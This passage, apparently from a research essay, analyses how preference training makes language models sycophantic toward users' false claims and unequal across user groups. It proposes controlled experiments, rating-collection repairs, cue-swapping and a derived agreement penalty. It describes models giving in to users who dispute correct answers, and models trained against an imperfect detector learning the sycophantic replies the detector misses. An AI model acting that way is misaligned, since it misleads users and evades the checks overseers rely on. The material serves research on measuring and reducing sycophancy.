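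The choice of test matters as much. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of giving in from 60.5% to 63.8% when a user disputed correct answers to maths and medical questions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used multiple-choice exam questions and shorter challenges, and reported a rise from 12% to 32% at the same stage. An investigator should choose the test before seeing the results, and preferably use more than one.

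A gap can also grow during preference training even if the raters treat everyone alike. Suppose the model starts by agreeing with group A 10% of the time and group B 5%. Raters prefer agreement 73% of the time whoever the user is, which corresponds to a reward tilt of 1. With $\beta = 2$, training adds 2 to the log-odds of agreement for both groups, so the model ends up agreeing with A 45% of the time and B 28%. The gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 17, but the difference in log-odds is still 0.75. Investigators should report both measures, because only a change in the log-odds difference suggests that preference training treated the groups differently.

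Even that wouldn't show that the raters caused the gap, because preference training also introduces new answers, a reward model with its own training history, and often an AI judge.

### The decisive experiment

To isolate the effect of who rates what, a company would keep the prompts, the answers and the base models the same, and change only the assignment of raters:

1. Collect messages from two groups of users, matched so that both groups make the same false claims.
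2. Have one model write several agreeing and correcting answers to each message.
3. Get ratings of every mixed pair from members of both groups.
4. Build two training sets of equal size from these ratings. In the matched set, every rating comes from the author's own group. In the random set, a coin toss decides which group's rating to use.
5. Train a reward model and then a chat model on each set, from the same base models and with the same $\beta$.
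6. Measure both agreement gaps on new claims.

Because both groups rate every pair, the two training sets contain the same texts. In the earlier worked example, the matched set would produce a gap of 37 points and the random set would produce none. The company should repeat the training with different samples of raters, since two models can differ by chance. If the gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the company would need about four or five runs per set to reliably detect a 10-point difference.

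A further set of ratings, from randomly assigned raters who can't see the user cues, would help to explain the results.

| Matched raters | Random raters | Random raters, cues hidden | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No gap | No gap | The groups of raters differ in how much they reward agreement |
| Gap | Gap | No gap | Raters of both groups react to who the user seems to be |
| Gap | Gap | Gap | The cause lies in the answers or the base models |
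| No gap, but more agreement with everyone | No gap | No gap | Raters favour users from their own group |

Keeping the answers fixed is essential because the choice of models that write them can affect how often the trained model gives in to users. In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large Qwen model wrote all the chosen answers and a tiny one wrote all the rejected answers. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in when a user disputed a correct answer. Training on those pairs produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

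Yet in the full dataset, when only one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. An auditor who examined only the choices would have predicted less sycophancy. So if one model wrote the answers for group A's prompts and another wrote them for group B's, a gap could appear that the raters didn't cause.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment, though several studies have done parts of it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar came closest by varying how often prompts matched their raters, but they simulated the raters' objectives, studied only the reward model and did not measure agreement. Ali and colleagues trained chat models on real ratings from different groups, but they studied toxicity and included no user cues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement in real ratings but did not train a model on them. A large company could probably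 afford the experiment, since it already pays for far more comparisons than the experiment would need.

### Changing how the company collects ratings

A company doesn't have to wait for a complete explanation before acting, but each repair works only on certain causes.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment within strata | Differences in taste between groups of raters | Raters may misread unfamiliar users, and overall sycophancy changes little |
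| Hiding user cues from raters | Raters' reactions to who the user is | Raters lose facts that a good answer may depend on |
| Checking facts before asking for preferences | Raters' mistaken beliefs, and sycophancy in general | Expert time, and it only works where there is a right answer |
| Training on copies with swapped cues | Shortcuts from a user cue to reward | It assumes that the cue should never affect the answer |
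| Adversarial removal of cues | Cues that are hard to edit out, such as dialect | It can destroy useful information |
| Agreement penalty | Amplification during training, whatever its source | It needs to detect false claims and agreement reliably |

Random assignment within strata means grouping prompts by the skills needed to judge them, then assigning raters at random within each group. A message in Hindi about antibiotics would go to a randomly chosen rater who reads Hindi and knows some medicine, whatever that person's politics, religion or region. The strata should reflect only those skills. If a company created a stratum for "rural users" and filled it with rural raters, it would be matching raters to users again. Random assignment within strata can't remove differences between them, so Hindi and English speakers could still get different treatment.

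Hiding user cues from raters works when a single pool of raters prefers agreement more for some users than for others. The company removes the profile and rewrites the message in a neutral style before showing it to raters, but trains the reward model on the original version. Raters then can't favour a party or a dialect, and the reward model still learns to handle real messages. However, a rater who doesn't know that the user is pregnant can't tell whether an answer about a drug is safe. Companies could remove only details that are irrelevant to the answer, but someone has to decide which details those are.

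When a question has a right answer, the most effective fix is probably to check facts before collecting preferences. A qualified person, or a model with access to sources, decides whether the claim is true. Raters then choose only between answers that pass this check. If one answer corrects a false claim and the other fails the check, the company records the correction as the winner.

Suppose the checkers make random mistakes in 10% of comparisons on group A's prompts and 5% on group B's. The apparent preference for agreement then falls to 10% and 5%. Starting from the usual agreement rate of 30% and with $\beta = 2$, the model would agree with either group less than 1% of the time, so the gap almost disappears even though the checkers err twice as often for group A. Mistakes matter more when they affect every comparison about a claim. If checkers consistently get 10% of group A's claims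 wrong and 5% of group B's, the model will learn those errors, and a gap of about five points could remain.

Many prompts contain no claim that anyone can check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader with separate labels for contested claims, religious or value-based claims, and personal experiences that nobody else can verify. A company could use similar labels to send only checkable claims to the fact-checkers. The researchers also suggest reweighting the data so that rewards for agreement aren't concentrated on the claims that need correction.

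### Training the reward model to ignore cues

A company that already has ratings can edit the data instead. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each comparison, put randomly chosen identity statements such as "I am a woman" in front of the two answers, and kept the original label. The statements no longer predicted which answer had won, so a reward model trained on these copies could gain little accuracy by relying on them.

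The method worked well for Llama 2 7B. Identity statements now changed the reward model's accuracy much less, and its accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed close to the original. Its preferences between gender statements fell to nearly zero, although it came to prefer answers with no statement. Training on statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, and vice versa, but less than training on statements about the same trait. A company therefore gets some protection, though not reliable protection, against cues it didn't think to include in training.

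To reduce an agreement gap, the company would swap the cues in the user's message. Each comparison about antibiotics would appear once with the Republican profile and once with the Democratic one, with the same answers and label. The average preference for agreement would then be the same for both cues. In the worked example, the model would agree with users with either profile 39% of the time, as it does when the raters are evenly mixed, but the company would need no new ratings.

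Swapping a sentence in a profile is easy, but swapping a dialect is hard because it requires rewriting the whole message. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the added statements don't change which answer people should prefer. That is reasonable for party membership and flu, but wrong for many medical questions, where the right answer can depend on age, sex or pregnancy. The company would have to exclude those questions from swapping.

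The company could use the adversarial method described earlier, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested, to remove traces of the user's group from the reward model's internal summary of the text. This doesn't require any rewriting, but the company would still need other kinds of rater to rate some prompts.

A summary with no trace of the user's group may also lose information correlated with that group. If older people ask more about heart disease, hiding age could make the reward model worse at judging answers about heart disease. A chat model trained on its scores might treat older and younger people more equally by giving both worse answers. After using this method, companies should check accuracy for each group as well as the gap between them.

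Removing the preference for agreement itself is even harder than removing the cues, because that preference was entangled with useful signals in the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

### Deriving the agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues instead leave the ratings and the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. They look for the smallest change to the trained model that stops it from agreeing more often than the starting model did. They measure this change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

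The smallest change shifts probability between the agreeing and correcting answers but keeps the relative frequencies within each class the same. This is equivalent to multiplying the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

The size of the factor follows from the earlier formula for training. If $p$ is the starting model's probability of agreeing, training changes the odds of agreement from $p/(1-p)$ to

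$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers. Multiplying the agreeing answers by $m_0/m_1$ restores the original odds. Subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from an answer's reward multiplies its probability by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the penalty has to satisfy $e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0/m_1$. This gives Theorem 6 of the paper:

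$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The maximum is there because training sometimes reduces agreement by itself, and then no penalty is necessary.

When each prompt has one agreeing and one correcting answer, $\lambda^*$ equals the reward tilt whenever the tilt is positive. In the worked example, group A's tilt is 0.62, so its prompts get a penalty of 0.62, which lowers agreement from 60% back to 30%. Group B's tilt is −0.20, so its prompts get no penalty and agreement stays at 22%.

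Shapira and colleagues point out that a separate penalty for every prompt would be too expensive at scale and might not work on new prompts. They suggest using a single penalty for all false claims, just large enough to return average agreement to its starting level. With equally large groups, that penalty is 0.28:

| Penalty on agreeing with false claims | Agreement with group A | Agreement with group B | Average | Gap |
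|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 22% | 41% | 37 points |
| Set for each prompt | 30% | 22% | 26% | 8 points |
| One global penalty of 0.28 | 46% | 14% | 30% | 32 points |

The global penalty achieves its target exactly, but the model still agrees with group A 16 points more often than before training and corrects group B more. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both groups' log-odds, so the difference between them stays the same. A company that monitored only the average would conclude that training had not made the model more sycophantic.

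Even the penalties for each prompt leave a gap of 8 points, because they only prevent increases. To bring group A down to 22% as well, the company would need to penalize agreement with that group by 0.82, the difference between the two tilts. And if the starting model had already agreed with A more than with B, that gap would count as acceptable under the theorem.

### What the penalty has to detect

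None of this would matter much if the company had a perfect detector of false claims and agreement. It could choose a global penalty of 2, and the model would agree with group A less than 3% of the time and with group B less than 1%. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, and cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced it when selecting the best of several answers. It is harder to know whether the model would keep the other benefits of preference training. Shapira and colleagues therefore argue for the smallest possible penalty, but they have not tested theirs on a trained model.

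Real detectors make mistakes, partly because people disagree about what counts as a model agreeing with a user. In a small trial by Li and colleagues, three annotators classified 48 conversations as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate, and pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on average. For the personal dilemmas in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, the figure was only 75%. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use did better, matching the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples, but it had reference information about whether each claim was valid.

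Training against a detector also makes the agreeing replies it misses more common. Suppose it misses 30% of the agreeing replies to group A, perhaps because they leave out a needed correction rather than openly endorse the claim. The penalty of 0.62 would then reduce agreement from 60% to 43% instead of 30%, and the detector would miss about 60% of the remaining agreeing replies. A company that checked the result with the same detector would measure 17% and think the penalty had worked better than planned.

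If the detector missed fewer of the agreeing replies to group B, the penalty itself would favour one group. A company should therefore measure the detector's errors separately for each user cue before training, and use human judges or a different detector to test the model afterwards.
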